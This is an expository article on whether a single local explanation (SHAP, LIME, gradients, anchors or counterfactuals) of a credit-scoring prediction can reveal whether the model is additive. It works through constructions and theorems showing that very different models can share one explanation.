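# Whether an explanation of a single prediction can show what kind of model made it

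## What a local explanation is and what counts as a model class

A loan applicant may receive a credit score from a machine-learning model, along with a list of how much each factor contributed to it. Suppose the average applicant scores 620, and this applicant's income adds 35 points, existing debts subtract 20, and eight years with one employer add 10, for a score of 645. This list is a local explanation, a summary of a trained model's behaviour for one input, which a separate program computes after training. Many authors call it a "local post-hoc explanation". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the usual reason for wanting one, that the most accurate models on large datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them.

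The list resembles a points table, a one-page scoring rule that assigns points for income, years in a job and so on. The bank's model may be a points table, or it may be a collection of several hundred decision trees in which the effect of a debt depends on income, age and a dozen other entries at once. With a points table, paying off a debt changes the applicant's score by the same amount whatever else changes in their life, but with the trees, the gain could disappear after a pay rise. The question is whether one score and one list are enough to determine which kind of model the bank runs. Nearly all the results on this question concern tabular data, where each input is a row of named values (the features), as in a loan application.

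### What the methods return

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat a local explanation as a statistic of a function. The method takes the whole function, one point and usually a data distribution, and returns a short vector, much as the mean reduces a distribution to one number. Five methods recur in the literature, and they retain quite different information about the function.

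SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, returns one number per feature. The numbers add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction, as in the applicant's list.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The paper warns that if the model being explained is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear summary.

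A gradient explanation is the vector of the score's partial derivatives at the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as one feature moves slightly. This suits smooth functions, but a decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero at nearly every input (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the input, and when it applies, the model almost always gives the same answer. Its precision is the share of cases under the rule that get this answer, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, computed such rules for a model made of 400 boosted trees and trained on lending data. One rule was that if the FICO score (a common American credit rating) is 649 or less, the model predicts "bad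 loan".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that works. Günther and colleagues call this a strong counterfactual, and they call any input with a different outcome a weak one. Practical software searches by rules of thumb, so it can't guarantee that the change it finds is the smallest.

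SHAP and LIME have a property that bears directly on the applicant's question. Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods describe a prediction with an expression of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d,$$

where each $z_j$ is a switch, 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. That is a sum with one term per feature, and it has this form for every model, however tangled. The resemblance between the applicant's list and a points table therefore comes from the method, and it is no evidence about the bank's model.

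### Additive models and their order

The precise version of a points table is a generalized additive model, or GAM. In its basic form it is a constant plus one function per feature:

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Each $f_j$ is a shape function. It need not be a straight line: the one for age could rise until 45 and then fall. The part of a prediction that depends on one feature alone is a main effect, and a GAM of order 1 has nothing else apart from the constant. A GAM of order 2 also allows terms in pairs of features:

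$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A pair term that no sum of one-feature functions can replace is an interaction. If debts cost an applicant 50 points on a low income and nothing on a high one, income and debts interact. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general definition. A function is a GAM of order $n$ if

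$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\ |S| \le n} f_S(x_S),$$

where $S$ runs over all groups of at most $n$ features and $x_S$ stands for the values of the features in the group.

Low-order terms count as readable because people can plot them. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the standard argument that a one-feature function is a curve on a graph and a two-feature function is a heatmap. Bordt and von Luxburg report that researchers often treat order 3 as readable too, though a three-feature term needs a stack of heatmaps and the number of terms grows quickly. With 20 features there are 20 curves, 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples.

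Every function of $d$ features is a GAM of order $d$, because a single term can include all the features. The definition therefore excludes functions only when the order is limited, so we classify a function by the smallest order that can represent it. From here on, "additive" without a number means order 1. Whether a model is additive also depends on which of its outputs we consider. A logistic regression is additive in its log-odds score, but the probability it reports is a nonlinear function of that score and is generally not additive.

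Additivity is only a stand-in for readability, and a model can have either one without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in their LIME paper that nobody can follow an additive model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly. Günther and colleagues study GAMs whose shape functions are trees of unlimited depth, so the curves can have any number of jumps even though the models have order 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up the most similar known cases, has interactions of very high order, but Bordt and von Luxburg still regard it as interpretable because a user can inspect those cases. Additivity does have an exact definition, so one can prove things about it. A bank could also plausibly use an additive model, since GAMs of order 1 or 2 often match the accuracy of the best models on tabular data, according to Enouen and Liu.

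### How SHAP divides a prediction

To credit a feature, SHAP compares the model's output with and without knowledge of that feature. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so the method needs a rule for what the output is when only the features in a group $S$ are known. This rule is the value function, $v(S)$, and two versions are in common use. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features at the applicant's values and averages over the others as they occur in the whole population:

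$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features and $X$ is a random member of the population. Observational SHAP averages only over people who share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Under both rules, $v$ of the empty group is the average prediction, and $v$ of the full group is the actual prediction $f(x)$.

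Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much $v$ changes when feature $j$ appears. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so the method averages over all $d!$ orders. The result is the Shapley value of feature $j$, a quantity from cooperative game theory:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

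The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. Along any single order the changes add up to the whole distance from the average prediction to the actual one, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. This is the efficiency property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathrm{E}[f(X)].$$

Suppose a model gives everyone 600 points and adds 80 for applicants who have both a permanent job and no debts. Half the population has a permanent job, half has no debts, and the two are independent, so the average score is 620. An applicant with both advantages scores 680, and knowing only one of them gives $v = 640$. The job adds 20 points if it comes first in the order and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The absence of debts also has a Shapley value of 30, and the two sum to the required 60.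 The explanation therefore lists two separate contributions of 30 points, although in this model neither advantage raises the score without the other. Bordt and von Luxburg proved more generally that individual Shapley values cannot reveal whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions.

The choice of value function matters when features are correlated. For example, suppose a model gives 600 points plus 80 for a permanent job and does not use debts, and the half of the population with permanent jobs is exactly the half without debts. For a debt-free applicant with a permanent job, interventional SHAP assigns 40 points to the job and 0 to the absence of debts. Observational SHAP assigns 20 to each, because knowing whether someone has debts is enough to know whether they have a permanent job. So a non-zero observational value does not show that the model depends on the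 feature. Enouen and Liu describe the contrast as one between the algebraic structure of the model and the statistical structure of the data. They prefer the observational version for their own purposes, partly because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a permanent job with debts in this population.

The interventional version addresses the form of the function more directly, and it is also the version most people see. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but they assumed independent features to make the computation practical, which turns the conditional average into the interventional one. Their widely used KernelSHAP program approximates interventional values. Below, "SHAP" without a qualifier means the interventional version.

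### Structure and training method

"Model class" can mean a set of functions with a shared structure, such as all additive functions or all decision trees of depth three. It can also mean the technique that produced the model, such as boosting or a neural network. The applicant's question is about structure, and answering it does not establish which technique was used.

Boosting builds a model as a sum of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. If every tree has a single split, each tree depends on one feature, and the sum is a GAM of order 1. A neural network made up of one subnetwork per feature, with the outputs added at the end, is also a GAM of order 1. The boosted model has staircase-shaped curves and the network usually has smoother ones, so the curves are a clue to which model is which. But if each feature takes finitely many values, like age in whole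 years, the two models can agree on every possible input. Someone with the complete table of inputs and outputs could then verify that the function is additive, but couldn't tell whether boosting or a neural network produced it.

By design, most of the explanation methods above cannot do better than that table. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical explanations. It observed that training can arrive at different internal parameters for the same function. Gradients satisfy the axiom. So does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network's layers, violate it. *Explaining Explanations*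 (2020) makes the same criticism of a method that detects interactions from the weights in a network's first layer, because those weights can differ greatly between two networks that represent the same function. Methods of this kind may carry traces of how a network is wired, but those traces are not facts about the function, and the methods need access to the network's interior.

Guessing a model's training method without seeing inside it is a separate research problem, and it takes many predictions. *Cracking black-box models*, by Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2025), addresses it for machine-learning techniques in general. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) tested 19 image classifiers from five families of network architecture. A second model named the right family 90.4% of the time from the classifiers' outputs on 100 images, and 94.8% of the time from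 outputs on 1,000 images, where chance would give 20%. These are good guesses, but they are limited to a known list of candidates, prove nothing about a single case, and do not use explanations.

### Three questions about additivity

Günther and colleagues formalise explanations by starting from a background class of functions, which represents what the recipient already knows, and keeping only those that agree with both the prediction and the explanation. In the bank example, the applicant would write down every function the bank might be using and cross out each one that disagrees with the score or with the list. The question "Does the explanation show that the model is additive?" then splits into three questions with different answers.

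- Can an explanation refute additivity? It does so if no additive function survives.
- Can it confirm additivity? For that, every surviving function has to be additive.
- Can it recover the function? Then exactly one function survives.

If both additive and non-additive functions fit the explanation, it doesn't show whether the model is additive. Confirming additivity is harder than refuting it, because additivity is a claim about all inputs. One reliable sign of an interaction anywhere is enough to refute it, but confirming it requires ruling out interactions even in regions nobody has examined. Recovering the model is harder still, since someone could know for certain that the bank uses a points table and still not know how many points it gives for an income other than their own.

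All three answers also depend on the background class. Günther and colleagues show that if the applicant already knows the score is a linear function of the features, one score and one gradient determine that function completely, which is recovery in the full sense. But every linear function is additive, so the applicant already knew the score was additive before seeing the gradient.

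## Proof by construction: two different models with one explanation

An explanation cannot show whether a model is additive if two models, one additive and one not, give the applicant the same score and the same list. Such pairs are easy to write down for SHAP once we know what a single SHAP value adds together.

### The decomposition behind a value function

One can usually write the same function as a sum of main effects and interactions in many ways, for instance by moving part of a pair term into the two main effects. "The main effect of income" therefore has no definite size until some rule selects one version. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that a value function is such a rule. It has to meet only two conditions: $v$ of the full group is the prediction, and $v(S)$ depends on the input only through the features in $S$. The interventional and observational versions both meet them. The decomposition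 is

$$f(x)=\sum_{S} f_S(x_S),\qquad f_S(x_S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For small groups this is plain subtraction. The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average prediction. The main effect $f_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ is the distance that knowledge of feature $i$ alone moves the expected prediction. The pair term

$$f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

is what remains of the pair's joint effect after subtracting both main effects, and larger groups work the same way.

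The earlier model adds 80 points for having both a permanent job and no debts. For an applicant with both, $v$ is 620 with neither feature known, 640 with one and 680 with both. That makes two main effects of 20 and an interaction of 20. A permanent job has a main effect even though the model's only rule is a conjunction, because people with permanent jobs score higher on average.

Another value function can give a different decomposition. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes a marginal decomposition, which underlies interventional SHAP, from a conditional one, which underlies observational SHAP. The choice between them can affect whether a model appears to have interactions. In the earlier example, permanent jobs and freedom from debt always go together, and the model adds 80 points for the job alone. The interventional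 rule gives a main effect of 40 for the job and nothing else. The observational rule gives a main effect of 40 for each feature and an interaction of −40, although the model is additive. When features are independent, the two rules give the same decomposition, which statisticians call functional ANOVA.

### Equal shares

The decomposition also runs in reverse: $v(S)$ is the sum of all terms $f_L$ whose features lie inside $S$. This makes the Shapley value easy to compute. As features appear in a random order, a term enters the total at the moment the last of its features appears. Each feature in the term is equally likely to be last, so over all orders a pair term splits in half, a triple term in thirds, and so on:

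$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \tfrac1d f_{1\dots d},$$

where the sums run over the features other than $i$. In the conjunction example, each feature receives its main effect of 20 plus half of the interaction, which makes 30. Game theorists have known since the early 1960s at the latest, from the work of John Harsanyi, that the Shapley value splits each term equally among its members. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, derived the interventional case from a constraint on the decomposition, with no appeal to game theory.

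A SHAP value is thus the sum of a feature's main effect and its shares of interactions, and the parts cannot be recovered from the sum alone. It follows from the formula that individual Shapley values cannot separate main effects from complex interactions, as Bordt and von Luxburg conclude.

### A product and a sum

The smallest example uses two independent features with mean zero and two models, $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and $g(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$. We explain both models at the point $(2, 3)$, where each predicts 6.

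| Known features | $v$ for the product $f$ | $v$ for the sum $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 3 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

For the product, knowing one factor leaves the expected output at 0, because the other factor averages to zero. Its main effects are therefore 0, and SHAP splits its interaction of 6 equally between the two features. The sum has main effects of 3 and 3 and no interaction. Both models therefore have the SHAP values $(3, 3)$, although they disagree at most other inputs. Observational SHAP gives the same result because the features are independent.

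*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result for both models in this example. In a linear model with independent features, feature $i$ receives credit equal to its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In a product of $d$ independent zero-mean features, every feature receives exactly $f(x)/d$, even if one factor is a hundred times larger than another. Identical credit for ten features would therefore be a reason to suspect a product, since an additive model would produce it only by coincidence. It would not be proof, because one can always choose an additive model's coefficients to produce the same credits.

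### An additive twin for any model

The same trick works for any model whose scores can be any real number. Start with the prediction $f(x_0)$, the average prediction and the interventional SHAP values $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ at the input $x_0$. For each feature, choose a band of values $A_j$ that contains the applicant's own value but not the whole population, and let $p_j$ be the share of people inside it. Define the shape function

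$$h_j(t) = \begin{cases}\phi_j & \text{if } t \in A_j,\\[2pt] -\phi_j\,\dfrac{p_j}{1-p_j} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the additive model

$$g(x) = \mathrm{E}[f(X)] + \sum_{j=1}^d h_j(x_j).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional SHAP recovers the shape functions of an additive model even when features are correlated. In the form that Günther and colleagues use, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is its shape function at the input minus that function's average. Each $h_j$ averages to zero over the population, so the SHAP value here is $\phi_j - 0 = \phi_j$, and the lists match. The predictions match too, because by the efficiency property the average prediction plus the SHAP values is $f(x_0)$. A constant feature has no such band, but its SHAP value is zero, so $g$ doesn't need a term for it.

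The applicant who scored 645 can build a twin of the bank's model by hand, as a points table with three rows. The applicant first chooses bands for income, debts and years with one employer so that each contains the applicant and half the population. The twin starts at 620 points, then adds 35 for an income inside its band, subtracts 20 for debts inside theirs and adds 10 for years in the job inside theirs. For a value outside its band, the sign is reversed. The twin gives the applicant 645 points and the same list of contributions as the bank's model, even if that model has several hundred trees.

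The reverse construction shows why a list can't confirm additivity either. Suppose the bank uses a points table. A third of applicants are permanent employees, a third are self-employed and a third are unemployed. Half have debts, independently of their job status. Then add a rule that gives self-employed people 40 points if they have no debts and subtracts 40 if they have debts, and does the opposite for unemployed people. The rule never applies to permanent employees, and its effect averages to zero for people with debts, for people without them, and overall. Every permanent employee therefore keeps the same score and SHAP values, although the model now has an interaction.

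The additive form of the list is no evidence of what kind of model made the prediction, because SHAP returns a sum for every model. Any number can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and Hiabu and colleagues point out that the terms have no definite values until the explanation method adds its own constraints.

If the recipient knows that the output has a fixed range, the numbers in the list can sometimes rule out an additive model. Suppose a model reports the probability of approval, giving 0% to applicants with debts and no permanent job and 100% to everyone else. Half the applicants have permanent jobs and half have debts, independently, so the average is 75%. For an applicant with a permanent job and debts, SHAP assigns +37.5 percentage points to the job and −12.5 to the debts. In an additive model with this list, people with permanent jobs would have an average approval probability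 of 75 + 37.5 = 112.5%, which is impossible, so the model cannot be additive on the probability scale. On a scale with no upper or lower limit, such as log-odds, an additive model with the same list always exists, so no list can rule out additivity.

### Gradients and LIME

The twin for a gradient explanation is the tangent plane,

$$\ell(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(x_j - x_{0,j}).$$

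The tangent plane to $f$ at $x_0$ is linear, hence additive, and has the same value and gradient as $f$ at that point. Unless the applicant already knows that the model is linear, this plane is only one of many candidates. A decision tree's gradient is zero at almost every input, so its tangent plane there is a constant that gives everyone the applicant's score.

Gradients do distinguish the two models in the table above. At $(2, 3)$ the product has gradient $(3, 2)$ and the sum has $(1.5, 1)$. One might hope that SHAP values and a gradient together would expose an interaction, but a slightly more flexible additive twin can match both. Give each feature the shape function

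$$h_j(t) = \phi_j + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(t-x_{0,j}) + a_j\,(t-x_{0,j})^2,$$

choose $a_j$ so that $h_j$ averages to zero, and add the average prediction as before. This is possible whenever the feature varies and has a finite variance. For the product at $(2,3)$, with both variances equal to 1, the coefficients are $a_1 = 0.6$ and $a_2 = 0.3$. The resulting additive model predicts 6, with SHAP values $(3,3)$ and gradient $(3,2)$, exactly like $x_1x_2$.

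LIME requires a different second model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version for tables of continuous features. This version divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, at the quantiles of the training data. To make an artificial case, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. It records a 1 for every feature where the case falls in the applicant's bin and a 0 elsewhere. It gives more weight to cases with more 1s, then fits a linear model to the 0s and 1s. With many samples, the coefficients approach fixed values, and the only information about the applicant that affects these values is which bins their features fall in.

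The tangent plane generally fails for LIME, because LIME draws its artificial cases from the whole range of the data, and a curved model and its tangent plane can differ greatly over that range. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, did find LIME coefficients proportional to the partial derivatives in a simplified setting, but only for linear models.

LIME's own fitted model works better. It is a constant plus a fixed number of points for each feature that falls in the applicant's bin, so it is a points table. Running LIME on this table reproduces it exactly by least squares. The table's score for the applicant may still differ from the original model's score, because LIME fits an average over many cases. Adding a small curve to one shape function inside the applicant's bin can remove this difference. The curve must supply the missing amount at the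 applicant's exact value and average to zero over the values LIME draws from that bin. Since LIME's 0s, 1s and weights are constant within a bin, the curve doesn't affect the coefficients when the sample is large.

So default tabular LIME can also give an additive model the same explanation as the original model, under the conditions of Garreau and von Luxburg's main theorem, which are ordinary least squares, a large number of samples and no feature selection. With few samples, the two explanations agree only up to sampling noise. Versions of LIME that create their bins differently, or use none, would need a separate construction.

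### Counting what the explanation discards

At one input, SHAP reduces the model to a value $v(S)$ for each of the $2^d$ groups of features. Measured from the average prediction, this leaves $2^d - 1$ free values, which game theorists call a game, with the features as players. SHAP turns them into $d$ numbers. The calculation is linear, so the changes to a game that leave every Shapley value the same form a linear space, the null space, of dimension

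$$2^d - 1 - d.$$

With two features, the null space has one dimension. In the table above, the two columns differ by 3 in both middle rows and agree in the others. With ten features, the game has 1,023 free values and the explanation has only 10, so the null space has 1,013 dimensions. With twenty features, it has more than a million. These counts understate the loss, because each $v(S)$ is usually an average over many outputs, and different functions can share all of these averages.

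The null space is built from simple games, one for each group $T$ of two or more features. The game for $T$ has value 1 when exactly one member of $T$ is known and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the features are revealed in, the first member of $T$ adds 1 and the second removes it. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so its average contribution is zero.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these building blocks to show that Shapley values can be an unreliable guide to ranking features. A common test of a ranking reveals the features one by one, from the top down, and adds up the values $v$ along the way. A good ranking reaches high values early. The paper proves that, for three or more features, the possible rankings can be divided into at least two sets so that the Shapley values don't determine which set contains the best-scoring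 rankings. Any game can be changed to put all of its best-scoring rankings in any chosen set while keeping every Shapley value the same. Two models can therefore have identical SHAP values at an input even though no ranking is best for both.

Replacing the Shapley value with a similar rule recovers only a little of the missing information. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) studies the semivalues, a family of credit rules that includes the Shapley value and treats all players alike. Any one rule yields at most $d$ independent numbers, and all of them together yield $d^2 - d + 1$. For ten features, that is 91 of the 1,023 numbers needed to specify the game. Fried gives an example of a four-player game in which every semivalue gives every player zero credit. The model $(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$, with independent zero-mean features, reproduces this game at the input where all four features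 equal 1. Each feature then has one interaction of +1 and one of −1, which cancel under any rule in the family.

These results concern all possible games, but trained models may occupy only a small part of that space. Fried measured how much of a game lies in the part that semivalues can detect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard examples from economics, such as sharing the cost of a runway, scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while random ten-player games averaged 0.089. Fried expects feature attribution to score towards the low end, but did not measure any trained models.

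*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of a related use of Shapley values, in which the players are training examples and the value is the trained model's performance. It gives an infinite family of three-player games whose Shapley values are all $(0, 0, 0)$, but argues that machine learning cannot produce arbitrary games and that the structure of the games it does produce could make Shapley values informative. The constructions prove that different models can have the same explanation, but they don't show how much of a typical model stays hidden.

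### When a main effect and an interaction cancel

The equal-share formula can also give a feature a value of zero when the model plainly uses it. Hiabu and colleagues' example is the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. The average prediction is 0.6. For a person at $(1, -0.7)$ the prediction is −1.1, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4, and the interaction is −0.8. Half of the interaction goes to $x_1$, so its SHAP value is

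$$\phi_1 = 0.4 + \tfrac12(-0.8) = 0.$$

The other feature receives the whole difference of −1.7. But $x_1$ also affects this person's prediction, since raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 would lower the prediction from −1.1 to −1.5.

The cancellation doesn't depend on correlation, although Hiabu and colleagues present it as a case of correlation and interaction acting together. If the two features are independent, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero for anyone with $x_2 = -1$. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) makes the general point that a SHAP value of zero does not mean a feature is irrelevant or inactive at that input. Even in an additive model, a zero means only that the feature's shape function takes its average value there.

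The additive model $0.6 + \tfrac{17}{7}x_2$ also produces this explanation for the person in the example. It has the same average prediction, the same prediction of −1.1 for this person and the same SHAP values of 0 and −1.7, but it does not use $x_1$.

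## General theorems on what one explanation rules out

The twins show that two very different models can share an explanation. An explanation might still help an applicant narrow down what the model could be, for instance by ruling out some of the scores that the bank might give to other people. Günther and colleagues defined what it means for an explanation to do this and worked out when four common methods meet the definition. They found that it depends mostly on what the applicant already knew about the model.

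### When an explanation is informative

The score and then the explanation $\mathcal E$ shrink the applicant's background class $\mathcal F$, the set of functions the bank might be using, to

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function that was previously possible. This condition is very easy to meet. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a decision tree with three levels of splits, and the explanation is a gradient of zero. A tree has no gradient at a split, so the explanation rules out every tree that splits at the applicant's exact income of £43,127. But for each of those trees, a tree that splits a penny lower instead is still possible, and it almost certainly gives everyone else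 the same scores.

The stronger requirement concerns other people's predictions. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ people. Each candidate function gives them a list of $n$ scores, and $\mathcal F|_S$ denotes all the lists that a class $\mathcal F$ can produce. The explanation is informative for this $n$ if

$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0.$$

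To be informative, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out a list of scores that was possible before. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure, based on how well a class can fit random labels. Anything informative by the old measure is also informative by the new one, so the negative results are now stronger.

An explanation can pass this test without being of much use. It passes even if it constrains the model only in a tiny region around the applicant, since a random sample might land there, and even if nobody knows how to extract the information. An explanation can fail because the class of models is too rich or because the applicant already knew its content. For example, if everyone knows that the score rises by exactly one point per unit of every feature, the gradient adds no information.

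A method is informative for a class if its explanations pass for every function in the class and almost every input, once $n$ is large enough. It is fully uninformative if they never pass for any $n$.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limits on degree and coefficients |
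| SHAP | trees of any depth; GAMs with such trees as shape functions | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limit on the slope, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
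| Counterfactual, provably the nearest | | trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

### Gradients

One score and one gradient determine a linear function completely. If the class is widened to include every differentiable function within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, the gradient becomes uninformative.

The proof starts with any candidate $g$ that gives the applicant the right score, and a ball around the applicant small enough to contain nobody from the sample. A new function equals the true model $f$ near the centre of the ball and $g$ outside it, with a smooth join in between. It has the right score and gradient at the applicant, stays within $\varepsilon$ of a line if the ball is small enough, and gives everyone in the sample the same score as $g$ did. Every list of scores that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible.

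A limit on the slope doesn't help, because the slope can still switch from one permitted value to another within a very short distance. What helps is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)^{\top}(x-x_0)\bigr|\le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the applicant scores 645, the score rises by 2 points per £1,000 of income at that point, and this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each further £1,000. Someone who earns £10,000 more and is otherwise identical must score between 660 and 670. Without a limit on how fast the rate changes, the gradient at the applicant's income puts no bound on the other person's score.

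Günther and colleagues also show that the limit doesn't have to hold everywhere. If the bank reports the gradient and guarantees that it changes only slowly within a certain distance of the applicant, the explanation becomes informative even for the class of all functions with continuous, limited slopes.

### SHAP on deep and shallow trees

SHAP depends on the model's outputs beyond the applicant's immediate surroundings, but only through certain averages. Each $v(S)$ with some features known and others unknown is an average over people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. The only other quantities SHAP uses are the applicant's own score and the population average. If all features are continuous, the probability that a random person has exactly the applicant's income, or exactly the same debts, is zero.

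This leaves room to change everyone else's score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A model can assign any score inside a tiny box around each of the other people in the sample, as long as the boxes avoid all points that share a value with the applicant. This shifts the population average slightly, so scores elsewhere have to offset it. If the boxes contain 0.1% of the population and raise scores there by 200 points on average, the overall average rises by 0.2 points. Lowering scores by 2 points in a separate region with 10% of the population cancels this. A deep enough tree can represent the resulting model.

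The same holds if the applicant knows that the model is additive, as long as the shape functions can be trees of any depth. We can keep the original shape functions for all features except income, and give the income curve a narrow spike at the exact income of each person in the sample, with whatever height produces the desired score. We then adjust the rest of the curve to preserve its average. So even an applicant who knows that the bank uses a GAM cannot use the list to rule out any scores for a sample of other people.

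One explanation can rule something out if the model is a tree of limited depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can give at most $2^K$ different scores. The simplest case is a tree with one split and two scores. The applicant scores 645, and the SHAP values add up to 25, so the population average is 620. The average lies between the two scores, so the other score must be below 620, and the applicant knows that nobody scores more than 645. For deeper trees, the proof finds a sample whose scores account for all the leaves. One leaf must then cover more than half the population, and if its score is high enough, the average is higher than the SHAP values allow.

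Two assumptions limit how far the negative results apply. The theorem describes trees with scores between −1 and 1, but its proof lets scores take any value. When scores must stay in that range, the result fails if a model gives everyone the top score or everyone the bottom score, because the applicant can tell from the SHAP values that the average is at the limit and deduce everyone's score. For any other tree, the construction above still works if the boxes are small enough.

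The assumption of continuous features matters more, because loan applications include ages in whole years and answers to yes/no questions. Günther and colleagues cover a related case, in which the model is constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is then informative, because a large enough sample can include someone from every cell, which determines the whole function and therefore its average. With ten features divided into ten intervals each, the sample must cover ten billion cells. If two features always have equal values, interventional SHAP can be uninformative even on a grid, because it uses the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and these outputs can change without changing the prediction for any real person.

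### Anchors and counterfactuals

Suppose that, according to an anchor, a model predicts "bad loan" for 97% of applicants with a FICO score of 649 or less. The other 3% could be anywhere among these applicants. For any finite group of them, and any choice of who in the group gets "good loan", a model can predict "good loan" in tiny boxes around the chosen people, with less than 3% of the rule's population inside, and make enough exceptions elsewhere to reach exactly 3%. The anchor is still correct, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular person in the group. If the anchor's precision is 100%, there are no exceptions, and the anchor is informative for trees of any depth.

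This example also shows how strict the definition is. A precision of 97% means that a randomly chosen person covered by the rule has a 97% chance of being predicted "bad loan", and most people would call that information. It doesn't count here because it makes some lists of predictions unlikely without ruling any out. Günther and colleagues leave extending the definition to such high-probability conclusions for future work.

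An ordinary counterfactual shows even less, since it gives the model's decision at only one other point. If the lender would have accepted the applicant earning £45,000, a sufficiently flexible model could still refuse someone earning £45,001. With a known limit on how fast the score changes with income, the counterfactual's score also determines some nearby decisions. If the score at £45,000 is 0.2 above the cutoff and can change by at most 0.05 per £1,000, the lender accepts every otherwise identical applicant whose income is within £4,000 of that figure.

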